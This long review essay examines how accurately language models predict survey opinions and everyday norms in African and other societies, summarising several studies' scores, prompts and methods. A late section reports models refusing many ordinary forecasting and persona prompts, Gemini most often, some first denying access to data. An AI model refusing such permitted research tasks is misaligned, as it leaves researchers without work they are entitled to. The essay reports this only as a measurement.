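Opinion surveys were among the easier tasks. The same Claude model scored −38 on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and −19 on how funny people find certain jokes. The table shows how the five best models did on four regional or national surveys. Hu and colleagues took the American questions from OpinionQA, a collection based on Pew's surveys.

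| Model | United States (OpinionQA) | Africa (Afrobarometer) | Europe (European Social Survey) | Latin America (Latinobarómetro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 47.8 | 44.5 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 66.3 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.3 | 48.7 | 39.9 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1 | 45.9 | 34.8 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.9 | 43.7 | 32.3 | 5.2 |

A score of 48 means the model's average error was about half that of predicting an even split. All five models predicted Americans' answers better than Africans', by 13 to 19 points. Letting Claude reason at length before answering made almost no difference.

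Every model also scored higher on Africa than on Europe, which is more surprising. The score depends on how easy an even split is to beat, and that varies with the questions, so I would not conclude that models understand Africans better than Europeans. Suppose that 19% of a public chooses each of the five answers about democracy, 4% don't know and 1% refuse. An even split over all seven options gives "don't know" and "refused" 14% each, which is far too much. A model that knew nothing about Africa, but gave those two options nothing and the other five 20% each, would score 79 if the formula were applied to that question alone. This can't be the whole explanation, since Latinobarómetro also offers "don't know" and its scores are very low. But it does mean scores for different surveys aren't directly comparable.

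### What the newest models are worth

Far stronger models have since replaced all of those in the table. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-6-astra and Claude-Fable-5.2, on 961 items from seven survey programmes, including Afrobarometer. Each item is one question in one country. They calculated how many randomly chosen people one would have to interview to get an equally accurate result, rather than giving a score out of 100.

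The calculation compares the model's squared error with that of a random sample. If a share θ of the public chooses an option, that option contributes θ(1 − θ) to the variance V of a single respondent's answer. For a question that splits the public 60/40, V is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. The expected squared error of a random sample of n people is V / n, so a model with an average squared error of G is as accurate as a random sample of r = V / G people. A model that forecast 70/30 where the truth was 60/40 would have a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which would make it as accurate as a sample of 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 people.

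Over all the surveys, the best model, Claude-Fable-5.2, predicted answers as accurately as a random sample of 23 respondents would, and GPT-6-astra matched a sample of 21. On Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA, even the best model matched a sample of only 13 to 17. On a question that splits the public 60/40, that corresponds to a typical error of 12 to 14 percentage points for each option. A random sample of 1,200 people, the usual size of an Afrobarometer survey, has a typical error of 1.4 points.

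A forecast can still be useful where interviews are scarce. Bang and colleagues prove that the best weighted average of the answers from n independent respondents and the forecast of a model worth r respondents is as accurate as n + r respondents. Adding a model worth 15 respondents to a national survey of 1,200 would reduce the typical error by less than 1%. Adding it to 20 interviews from one remote district would reduce the error by about a quarter if the model forecast that district as well as it forecasts whole countries, which is doubtful.

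These figures are averages, and the errors vary widely between questions. The best model did better than 23 respondents on three-quarters of the questions, but the tenth of questions it predicted worst accounted for half of its squared error. A user who asks about Zambian opinion will usually get a tolerable forecast and occasionally a very bad one, with no obvious way to tell which.

Asking a second model is a poor way to check a model's prediction, because the models make largely the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. The combined prediction of all sixteen models was as accurate as a survey of 25 respondents, barely better than the best model alone. Copying another country's real answer to the same question was as accurate as a survey of 10 respondents, better than any of the five smaller open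 models tested.

Models may also have been trained on some of the results they were forecasting. Claude-Fable-5.2 was worth 345 respondents on questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American survey, which looks more like memory than inference. To rule this out, Bang and colleagues collected 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models' training had ended. Those polls come mainly from the United States and western Europe, so they do little to rule it out for Africa. Afrobarometer's Round 9 results were public long before these models existed, so the figure of 13 to 17 may be somewhat too high.

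Giving a model real results from the same survey helped more than consulting other models. In weekly American polls, Claude-Fable-5.2's predictions were worth 31 respondents without such results and about 50 when the prompt contained the results for half of the questions. On 815 items from the older surveys, the gain was only about a fifth. If the gain were similar in Africa, a model worth 15 respondents would be worth about 18.

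### What a continental average can hide

A single Afrobarometer score doesn't describe any country in particular, and how much it hides depends on how the researchers combined the countries.

Pooling answers across countries can hide a model's errors. In Round 10, 88% of respondents in Mali and 13% in Botswana called Russia's influence positive. A model that forecast 50% for both countries would be wrong by 38 points in Mali and 37 in Botswana. If we pool the two countries with equal weight, the true figure is 50.5%, and the same model is off by only half a point because its errors cancel. Pooling would especially hide the errors of a model that tends towards compression, that is, one that makes societies look more alike than they are.

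The models probably forecast answers one country at a time, and the researchers then averaged the scores, though the paper is not entirely clear about this. SimBench has 500 test cases for Afrobarometer, more than the 213 questions could yield if answers were pooled across countries, and an appendix counts cases by country. But Hu and colleagues also write that they aggregated the answers of all participants in a dataset. If they did so without the weights that Afrobarometer (2026) supplies for this purpose, countries with larger samples would count for more.

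In that case, opposite errors don't cancel, but a good forecast for Ghana can still offset a bad one for Mali. A model that missed by 5 points in one country and 45 in the other would have the same average error as one that missed by 25 in both. Breaking the score down by country wouldn't help much, because 500 cases spread over 39 countries leave about 13 for each, too few to tell whether a model predicts answers better for Malawi than for Senegal.

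### Why divided publics are harder for chat models

Hu and colleagues also wanted to know what instruction tuning does to forecasts. They compared 13 text predictors with the versions of the same models that had gone through instruction tuning, and sorted the questions by how divided the public was. Their measure of division is normalised entropy:

H = −( p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … ) / log K

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the public that chose each answer, and K is the number of possible answers. H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when every answer is equally popular. The 70/20/10 public has an entropy of 0.73.

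On questions where people largely agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as entropy rose and reached zero at about 0.8. On the most divisive questions, tuning lowered the score. The correlation between entropy and the average gain was −.94.

Pew's moral questions show what this could mean for African publics. If we group the answers into "morally unacceptable" and everything else, Nigerian opinion on homosexuality (96% to 4%) has an entropy of 0.24, Kenyan opinion on divorce (30% to 70%) has 0.88, and South African opinion on homosexuality (49% to 51%) has almost exactly 1. If the pattern holds for these questions, instruction tuning should improve forecasts for Nigeria on homosexuality, and worsen them for South Africa on homosexuality and Kenya on divorce, where public opinion contradicts a simple picture of "African values".

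Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each stage of training rewards. A text predictor is penalized heavily for giving a very low probability to something people do write. If a fifth of the texts on a subject express a minority view, the predictor does best by giving that view about a fifth of its probability. Instruction tuning instead rewards preferred answers, and a model can get nearly all of that reward by always giving the most preferred one. Its answers therefore become less varied than the opinions in its training text.

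Instruction tuning makes models' answers less varied, but it also makes models better at following instructions, including the instruction to think about a particular group. Hu and colleagues estimated statistically that the lost variety lowered scores by 1.7 points and the other effects of tuning raised them by 6.5, a net gain of 4.7. All the best models in SimBench were instruction-tuned, and the best model without instruction tuning scored only 15.9.

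The correlation of −.94 describes averages over groups of questions, and averaging removes most of the noise. In a regression on individual forecasts, entropy, the model and the dataset together explained only about 17% of the variation in error, so entropy is a weak guide to whether a model will get a particular question right.

The comparison also changed both the tuning and the way answers were measured. The researchers read off the probabilities that the untuned models gave to each option, but asked the tuned models to state percentages. This was reasonable, because the tuned models did far worse when judged by their probabilities, often scoring below zero. A chat model may be able to state that Kenyans are divided on divorce, yet give the same reply nearly every time when told to answer as a Kenyan.

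### Religious and other groups

In a second test, Hu and colleagues asked the models to predict the answers of people who share one characteristic, such as an age group or a religion. They took 6,343 cases from five large surveys, including 1,531 from Afrobarometer, and compared each model's score for the group with its score for the general population on the same question.

| Characteristic named in the prompt | Change in score |
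|---|---|
| Religious practice or degree of religiosity | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Urban or rural home | −3.2 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

The researchers deliberately chose questions on which groups differ most, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller. The order of the losses is still informative. Models lose little when predicting the answers of women or young people, and a good deal when predicting those of people who pray often or never.

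The loss of 9.9 points includes no African data, because SimBench divides Afrobarometer's respondents by religious affiliation but not by practice. The evidence on practice comes from the American, European and Latin American surveys. There are reasons to expect trouble with both practice and affiliation in Africa. Where most people are religious, the word "religious" singles out a less distinctive group than it does in Sweden, and Pew found that unaffiliated South Africans are often far from secular.

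Afrobarometer also records characteristics that would allow a more local test, such as ethnicity, whether a respondent has a bank account, and how often the household goes without a cash income. Hu and colleagues used them, but they report results for broad categories across all five surveys, so we don't know how well the models predict the answers of poor Malawians or Luo speakers in Kenya.

### Synthetic respondents in Kenya

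A researcher can create hundreds of imaginary respondents and have a model answer the whole questionnaire once for each, instead of asking it for percentages. Some companies hope to save money on interviews this way. GeoPoll, a firm that sells surveys, tried it in Kenya, and *What do Bots Eat for Breakfast?* (Lau, Becker and Kibuacha, 2024) describes the results.

In September 2024, GeoPoll interviewed 1,012 Kenyan adults by phone, 93% of them in Swahili and the rest in English. For each respondent, Lau and colleagues wrote a persona prompt with the same age, gender, province, education, occupation and household equipment. One persona was a 23-year-old man with primary education who had no television and lived in a town in Coast province. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini then answered the same questionnaire for every persona, once in English and once in Swahili.

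The predictions were poor, even for plain facts of daily life. The figures below are percentages of respondents. Lau and colleagues put the laptop question only to people who go online every week.

| Question | Real Kenyans | Llama, English | Llama, Swahili | GPT-4o-mini, English | GPT-4o-mini, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate cereals at breakfast | 72 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ate vegetables at breakfast | 7 | 96 | 73 | 40 | 91 |
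| Ate meat at lunch | 6 | 98 | 57 | 100 | 97 |
| Uses the internet weekly | 65 | 99 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Goes online by laptop or desktop | 14 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Received humanitarian aid in the last two years | 8 | 17 | 4 | 21 | 91 |
| Names the UN among the most effective aid providers | 7 | 80 | 69 | 98 | 92 |
| Names local authorities among them | 84 | 71 | 70 | 86 | 59 |

The two questions about aid providers come closest to opinion and values. Real Kenyans overwhelmingly named local authorities and seldom the UN, while the simulated ones named the UN as often as local authorities or more often. The simulated answers roughly match the picture in international reports on aid, but nobody has traced the error to its source.

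Real respondents with less schooling went hungry more often, but the synthetic answers also mostly failed to reproduce this pattern. Lau and colleagues looked for it with three questions about hunger in each of the four synthetic datasets and found it in 4 of the 12 cases. In Llama's English answers, the share who had repeatedly had no food in the house was 96% both among those who had not finished primary school and among those who had completed secondary school. Synthetic answers can therefore be useless for finding out who is in need even when their average is roughly right.

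Prompting in Swahili brought no consistent improvement. Over 13 kinds of food, the average error in percentage points was:

| Meal | Llama, English | Llama, Swahili | GPT-4o-mini, English | GPT-4o-mini, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 31 | 38 | 26 | 30 |
| Lunch | 36 | 24 | 28 | 38 |
| Supper | 32 | 24 | 27 | 35 |

Prompting in Swahili instead of English reduced Llama's errors in two of three comparisons and increased GPT-4o-mini's in all three. Lau and colleagues conclude that there was no meaningful or consistent difference between the languages. I agree that the differences weren't consistent, but on single questions they were sometimes very large. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, 21% of the simulated Kenyans received aid in English and 91% did in Swahili. Llama's Swahili answers also contradicted its prompts, which gave a quarter of the personas manual jobs, though none reported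 having one when asked.

GeoPoll has a commercial interest in synthetic respondents failing, and the paper ends by recommending organisations such as GeoPoll as research partners. But the paper includes the detailed figures, and errors this large are clear however they are interpreted. The telephone survey also has weaknesses, including a response rate of 2.7%, and GeoPoll used quotas for age, gender and region to compensate. A skewed sample might explain a ten-point gap in internet use, but it can't explain why 6% of real Kenyan respondents and nearly all the synthetic ones said they had eaten meat at lunch.

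The choice of models matters more. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that scored −0.15 in SimBench, no better than an even split, and GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model even in 2024. The models' answers also included almost no cereals at any meal, which is odd enough to suggest that they misread the question or its options, perhaps by taking "cereals" to mean breakfast flakes. Lau and colleagues didn't try other wordings.

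Country differences have also appeared in tests on more political questions than breakfast. Better models would surely predict the breakfast answers more accurately. Lau and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Qu and Wang, who simulated votes and views on the economy and the environment in six countries. The simulations matched real answers best in the United States and worst in South Africa, the only African country of the six. It is also unclear whether personas are worth the extra effort. When Bang and colleagues had recent models play panels of sixteen individuals, the results were not consistently better than when they asked the same models for percentages.

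## Four ways of asking a model about Kenya, Egypt and Morocco

To see how a model represents Kenyan opinion, a researcher can tell it to play a Kenyan or ask it how a Kenyan would answer. Many studies pick one of these without explaining why. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, by James Wedgwood and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compares them. The researchers put 101 questions from the seventh wave of the WVS to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, covering 13 countries, including Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. Newer models now outperform all four, but few studies compare so many ways of asking.

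### One question, four prompts

One of the questions is how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 ("not at all important") to 10. For Kenya, the model receives the question and its answer options after one of these openings:

| Prompt | Opening words | What the model has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | none | Its default answer |
| User's country | "I am from Kenya." | An answer to a Kenyan user |
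| Persona | "Answer as if you are from Kenya." | The answer of a Kenyan it plays |
| Forecast | "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" | A prediction |

For Egypt and Morocco, the whole prompt is in Arabic, so the language-only prompt is the same for both countries and nothing in it identifies which one the researchers mean. For Kenya, the language-only prompt is the plain English question.

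The second prompt doesn't ask the model to change anything. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should adapt to a user's country, which is a question about the model's aims.

Every prompt ends by telling the model to choose one of the listed options and, if unsure, the one that "best matches your view". A forecast prompt therefore asks for a Kenyan's answer and then for the model's own view, which is odd and may have made the forecasts worse.

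### How the study scores an answer

Each model answered each question once per prompt and country, giving 21,008 responses. The researchers compared each response with the answers of people in that country who had been interviewed in the same language. For the language-only prompt, they compared responses with the answers of everyone interviewed in that language, whatever the country.

When the answers have an order, the researchers counted steps along the scale, as Liu and colleagues did, but without subtracting the result from 1, so a perfect match is 0. For unordered answers they used the total variation distance. Suppose that 60% of a public calls something very important, 30% rather important, 10% not very important and nobody not at all important. The possible model answers have these distances from the public:

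| Model's answer | Distance from the public |
|---|---|
| Very important | 0.17 |
| Rather important | 0.23 |
| Not very important | 0.50 |
| Not at all important | 0.83 |

The baseline gap is the distance between the public and the model's answer to the plain English question. The response gap is the distance between the public and the model's answer under the prompt being tested. The shift is the distance between those two model answers. The study's main measure is the improvement:

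directional alignment = baseline gap − response gap

If the model's answer changes from "not very important" by default to "very important" as a forecast, the gap falls from 0.50 to 0.17. Directional alignment is +0.33, and the shift is 0.67, or two steps out of three. If the answer instead changes from "very important" to "rather important", the shift is 0.33 but directional alignment is −0.07, so the forecast is slightly worse than the default answer.

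Even the best answer in the table leaves a distance of 0.17, because one answer can't match a divided public. The distance can be much larger. *World Values Survey* (2024), a catalogue page from the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), lists American answers on the importance of God. About 40% of those who answered chose 10 and 16% chose 1. The best single answer, 8, is still 0.33 from the American public, and the most common answer, 10, is 0.36 away. If everyone in a country chose 10, that answer would have a distance of zero. Models therefore have more room to improve on this measure where people agree.

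### Forecasts came closest for three of the four models

The forecasting prompt reduced GPT-5.4's average gap from 0.343 to 0.270, or by about a fifth. A single answer can't bring the gap to zero on questions that divide the public, so the prompt closed a larger share of the gap that a single answer could close.

The table gives the average directional alignment over all 13 countries.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
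|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

Forecasting was clearly best for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen. For Claude, it made no difference whether the prompt mentioned the user's country, set up a persona or asked for a forecast. Claude's default answers were closer to the publics than GPT-5.4's, but its forecasts were farther away than GPT-5.4's, at 0.293. Asking for a forecast changed Claude's answers a good deal, by 0.209 on average, but didn't bring them much closer to the publics.

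The "I am from" prompt had a similar effect on GPT-5.4, with a shift of 0.166 and an improvement of only 0.007. Part of that shift comes from the change of language, because the researchers measured every shift from the English answer. Still, when people mention their country, GPT-5.4 may give them a different answer that is hardly more typical of that country.

A separate project found the same advantage for forecasting on sensitive questions. Zahraei and Asgari (2025), in *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?*, assembled 864 survey questions covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, seven of them African: Algeria, Egypt, Libya, Mauritania, Morocco, Sudan and Tunisia. A later version of the paper, *The Alignment Veto*, reports results for 26 models, scoring from 0 to 1 how close a model's answer is to the country's average answer. On 29 questions classed as sensitive, telling a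 model to imagine being an average citizen raised the score by 0.031 over asking the plain question, while asking how an average citizen would respond raised it by 0.081. On less sensitive questions, the choice between these two prompts hardly affected the score.

The forecasting prompt improved the average answer but made the full split of answers slightly less like the public's. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two splits are identical, rose from 0.435 to 0.451. Asking for a forecast is therefore a better way to estimate what the average Moroccan thinks, but a forecast of the average is a poor guide to how much Moroccans disagree.

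### Changing only the language

Changing the language of the question changed the models' answers but didn't reliably bring them closer to the answers of people who speak that language. GPT-5.4's answers shifted by 0.137 on average, about half as much as under forecasting, and ended up 0.005 farther from the speakers' answers. Across the four models, the effect ranged from −0.034 for Qwen to +0.012 for Gemini.

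This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found in 2025 that switching to a country's language helped in more than 82% of 240 comparisons, but the two studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues counted how often the answers improved, however slightly, while Wedgwood and colleagues averaged the size of the changes, so a few large errors can outweigh many small gains. Liu and colleagues also asked for percentages, which can improve slightly, whereas a single answer either changes to another option or stays the same. Their 240 comparisons are not independent, because they come from 80 pairs of model and country, each measured against three baselines.

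Language is also a weak clue to a country. A question in Arabic could come from Rabat, Cairo or Baghdad, and models seem to have trouble telling the countries apart even when the prompt names one. In *The Alignment Veto*, all 14 Arabic-speaking countries received identical answers to 46.5% of questions when the prompts were in English and to 66.5% when they were in Arabic. Iraq and Sudan received nearly the same answers throughout. Publics in the region agree on a lot, so some identical answers are accurate, but that agreement doesn't depend on the prompt's language. The models were also less accurate in the local languages (Arabic, Persian and Turkish), where the forecasting prompt scored 0.661, compared with 0.694 in English.

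Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, reached a similar conclusion about civic and moral judgments. The model they tested gave different answers when prompted in different languages, but these differences didn't match the moral differences that surveys find between countries.

### The three African countries

Egypt and Kenya were consistently among the countries with the largest gains from forecasting. Wedgwood and colleagues don't name Morocco in that group, but they give an average for three Arabic-speaking countries, Morocco, Egypt and Jordan. Under forecasting, average directional alignment for the three was 0.121 for Gemini, 0.114 for GPT-5.4, 0.088 for Qwen and 0.036 for Claude. Each figure is well above that model's average for the 13 countries. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, forecasting beat the persona prompt in every country.

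By comparison, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for Canada and 0.010 for Great Britain. Qwen's forecasts for all three were worse than its default answers.

Directional alignment measures improvement, so these figures don't mean that models understand Egyptians better than they understand Americans. A model whose default answers are already fairly close to American ones has little room to improve when told to think of Americans. Its default answers are far from Egyptian ones, and it can get closer simply by giving more religious and traditional answers. Wedgwood and colleagues describe this as retrieving a coarse but directionally correct picture of the country. In SimBench, which measures accuracy instead, all the leading models predicted American answers better than African ones.

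A model's coarse picture of a country can also be wrong. Moroccans are slightly more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but GPT-5.4 forecast that they would be less optimistic. The model may have learned to associate religious societies with distrust of science, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais-2-8B-Chat, a model built for Arabic, and it did no better. For the three Arabic-speaking countries, its forecasts were on average 0.022 farther from the public than its default answers, while the persona prompt brought its answers 0.004 closer. Specialising in Arabic didn't make up for the other differences between Jais and the commercial models, but it may still help, since Jais is probably much smaller.

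### Religion was easier than trust in institutions

The gains were concentrated in a few subjects. Under forecasting, GPT-5.4 and Qwen both gained 0.187 on questions about religion and science, and Gemini gained 0.175. The models improved most on questions about belief in God and the importance of God, and on choices between freedom and security or between the environment and economic growth. These figures cover all 13 countries, so they don't show the gains on each subject in the African countries alone.

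The researchers also grouped questions into ten themes, such as religiosity and gender equality, and scored every answer from 0 to 1 according to how religious or egalitarian it was. They checked whether the prompt brought the model's score closer to the public's average. On religiosity, GPT-5.4 gained 0.384, Qwen 0.360 and Gemini 0.266. The models also improved on gender roles, but less evenly. GPT-5.4 got the broad differences between countries right, but its answers were too egalitarian for Argentina and Canada and not egalitarian enough for Great Britain.

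The models did much worse on questions about democracy and trust in institutions. Qwen's forecasts were slightly farther from public opinion than its default answers were on both subjects. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust, failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents report, and compressed its forecasts for several distrustful countries toward the middle.

Wedgwood and colleagues think that models do best on differences that are easy to see from outside. Many texts mention that Egypt is a religious country, whereas confidence in the courts or in the fairness of elections depends on how particular institutions have behaved. That confidence can also shift after a scandal or a change of government, while the importance of God changes slowly. The scoring may exaggerate the contrast, because a single answer is closest to people's views when they agree. In Pew's surveys,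 92% of Kenyans call religion very important in their lives, so a model that gives that answer can easily score well. When people are split over whether to trust the government, even a perfectly informed model has to give an answer that many of them reject.

This pattern is awkward for African users. A model that gives more religious answers when someone mentions Kenya will look well informed, but it may still misrepresent what Kenyans think of their parliament or elections.

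### Which Kenyans, and which answers

The Kenyan results cover only people interviewed in English. The WVS also had a Swahili questionnaire for Kenya, which IHSN lists, but the study left those interviews out. They may be the majority, since 67.6% of the 2,400 Kenyan interviews in Afrobarometer's Round 9 were in Swahili and 25% were in English, according to the World Bank's *Language of interview (Q103)*. Kenyans who choose English probably have more schooling than those who don't.

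The WVS sample already leans that way. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) counts 1,266 Kenyan respondents, and the World Values Survey Association's *Survey Methodology Report* compares them with official population figures:

| Group | Population | WVS sample |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 41% | 56% |
| Aged 60 and over | 7% | 2% |
| No schooling | 16.3% | 4% |
| University, college or technical training | 17.2% | 44% |

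The survey team left the report's column for weighted figures empty, so "Kenya" in this study means young, well-educated Kenyans who were comfortable being interviewed in English. Their opinions may be closer to a model's default answers than those of older or rural Kenyans. If so, the baseline gap understates how far the model's answers are from the views of Kenyans as a whole. The study used no sub-Saharan language, so it doesn't show how a prompt in Swahili would affect the answers, though other researchers have tested that.

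Refusals make the models harder to compare. GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer to 96.7% of the forecasting prompts, Qwen to 96.3%, Claude to 92.7% and Gemini to only 79.0%. Gemini refused most often in Arabic, so its leading score for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco is based only on the questions it answered. If we count every missing answer as no improvement, Gemini's overall gain falls from 0.075 to about 0.059, while GPT-5.4's falls from 0.073 to about 0.071.

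Role play may itself cause refusals. On the sensitive questions in *The Alignment Veto*, models refused 24.1% of English persona prompts, 21.8% of plain questions and 17.6% of forecasts. The true rates are lower, because the automatic judge counted some answers as refusals. When people checked 500 of the counted refusals, they found an answer in 27%. Typically the model had said it had no access to the data or no personal opinions, then given a number.

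### Knowing an opinion and expressing it

A model has information about what a public thinks if it can accurately predict that public's answers. It answers as the public would if, over many runs in that role, its answers split the way the public's do. For example, a model could correctly predict that 30% of Kenyans object to divorce but still accept divorce every time it answers as a Kenyan.

GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen all gave better answers when forecasting than when playing the role of someone from the country, so a lack of information alone can't explain their poorer role play. But Wedgwood and colleagues took only one answer per prompt, so we can't tell from their study whether the models could predict how divided each public was.

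Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested this more directly with three open models, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They told each model to respond as a typical member of a public in the WVS, and recorded both the percentage it stated for each option and the probability that it would choose that option if it simply answered. On 37% of the questions, the model gave the highest percentage to one option but was most likely to choose another.

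The stated percentages were closer to the public's answers, scoring 0.843 to 0.875 out of 1, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for the probabilities. They were hardly better at identifying the most popular answer, and almost all of their advantage came from better matching how spread out the public's answers were. On the entropy scale, where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means an even split, real publics averaged 0.77 and the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87. The models' own answers scored only 0.17 to 0.51, so they were heavily concentrated on one or two options.

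Some of a model's apparent knowledge of a country may therefore come from spreading its percentages widely across the possible answers. Such forecasts will do well with any divided public, even one the model has learned nothing about. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo for percentages without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match among 66 countries and territories, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be nearly evenly spread. A convincing test of knowledge has to check whether a model's forecasts change correctly from one country to the next.

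*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already described this difference, which it called the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". It proposed getting around the gap by asking the model for percentages and having an ordinary program draw the individual answers. A firm that wanted a hundred synthetic Kenyan respondents could ask the model what share of Kenyans object to divorce and, if the estimate was 30%, randomly choose thirty respondents to object. The answers would be no more accurate than the model's estimate, but they would vary between respondents.

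Instruction tuning seems to make models exaggerate the differences between groups. In a case study of economic opinion, *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were better at stating percentages, while plain text predictors were better at giving answers that varied between groups as real people's do. The text predictors showed differences between groups at about 70% of their real size, and the instruction-tuned models showed them at about twice their real size. If the same holds for nationality, a chat model told to play a Kenyan would tend to play one who differs more from an American than most Kenyans do.

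## Everyday norms in 90 societies

When chat models estimate how societies judge ordinary behaviour, such as singing on a bus or bargaining in a restaurant, they make the societies look much more alike than they are. This finding comes from *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), which compared four models' estimates with survey ratings from 90 societies. In role play, chat models may instead exaggerate group differences.

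The human ratings come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, whose results Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues published in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). The study combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, such as laughing out loud in a library. Its 25,422 participants rated scenarios on a six-point scale from −2.5 ("extremely inappropriate") to +2.5 ("extremely appropriate"). Each participant rated only some of the scenarios, so a society's average for one scenario is typically based on about 54 ratings.

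Ratings of everyday behavior vary far more between situations than between societies, so people who move abroad can mostly rely on the manners they grew up with. Societies that put care and personal freedom above loyalty, authority and purity are generally more permissive. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* places societies on a scale of how strongly they hold this preference, with Ethiopia lowest and Sweden highest. In the 71 societies of its main analysis, position on the scale accounted for 57% of the variation in overall permissiveness, so a model could roughly estimate a society's general strictness from that position alone.

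Sixteen of the 90 societies are African. Judging by the country labels on one of the survey's charts and by where its co-authors work, they are Algeria, Benin, Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Somaliland, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Kenya, Ghana and South Africa seem to be missing. But the list fills some gaps left by the other surveys by including Portuguese-speaking Mozambique and several French-speaking countries south of the Sahara.

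### Two ways to misjudge differences

Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to forecast the average rating that people in a named society would give a scenario. Each model answered five times for every society and scenario, for a total of about 67,000 answers per model.

A model can underestimate how much societies differ, and it can misjudge which are stricter. The invented figures below show how four societies rate singing on a bus and how three models estimate those ratings.

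| | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Society B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Society C | −0.40 | −0.20 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Society D | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Spread, relative to the survey's | | 50% | 100% | 47% |
| Correlation with the survey | | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

Model 1 puts the societies in the right order but halves every difference. Model 2 gets the size of the differences right, but its estimates are no guide to which society is stricter. Model 3 makes both mistakes and rates A, the most permissive society, as slightly stricter than D, the strictest.

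The researchers measured the size of the differences with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average:

relative spread = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies / standard deviation of the survey averages across societies

They calculated this ratio and the correlation for each scenario, then averaged each measure over the 150 scenarios. The real models were much like the invented Model 3. The last two columns show, in points on the rating scale, the average distance between estimate and survey, and how much stricter the model's estimates were overall.

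| Model | Relative spread | Correlation | Average error | Too strict by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

A correlation of .33 means that the estimates account for only about a tenth of the variation between societies in a typical scenario. Chance in the survey explains little of the mismatch. Each society's average comes from about 54 ratings, so chance makes societies look more different than they are, but correcting for this raises the spread of the models' estimates to only 47% to 54% of the survey's. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raises the correlations to between .26 and .40. The models' estimates still understated the differences between societies when the question was worded differently.

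The models understated the differences between countries but exaggerated how much good and bad manners differ. Within a single society, they spread their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the respondents did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme ratings doesn't explain why they understated the differences between countries.

The models' estimates reflect the rules that most societies share. Within a society, they correlated with the survey averages at .83 to .87 on average. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) had found that models estimated norms better than nearly all individual people, but its evidence came only from the United States. Across the 90 societies, Claude's estimates were closer to the local average than 82% of respondents' own ratings were, but this share ranged from 17% to 99% depending on the society.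 For GPT-5.4, the average was 46%.

Eriksson and colleagues first noticed the compression in GPT-5's answers. Before questioning the other three models, they publicly registered a prediction that it would recur. It recurred in all three, so the finding doesn't rest on searching one dataset for patterns.

### Kissing is easier than talking

The models distinguished between societies much better for some behaviours than for others. For GPT-5, the average correlation was .62 for kissing on the mouth, .58 for flirting and .42 for cursing, but only .12 for bargaining and for using a mobile phone, .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The order was nearly the same for the other models.

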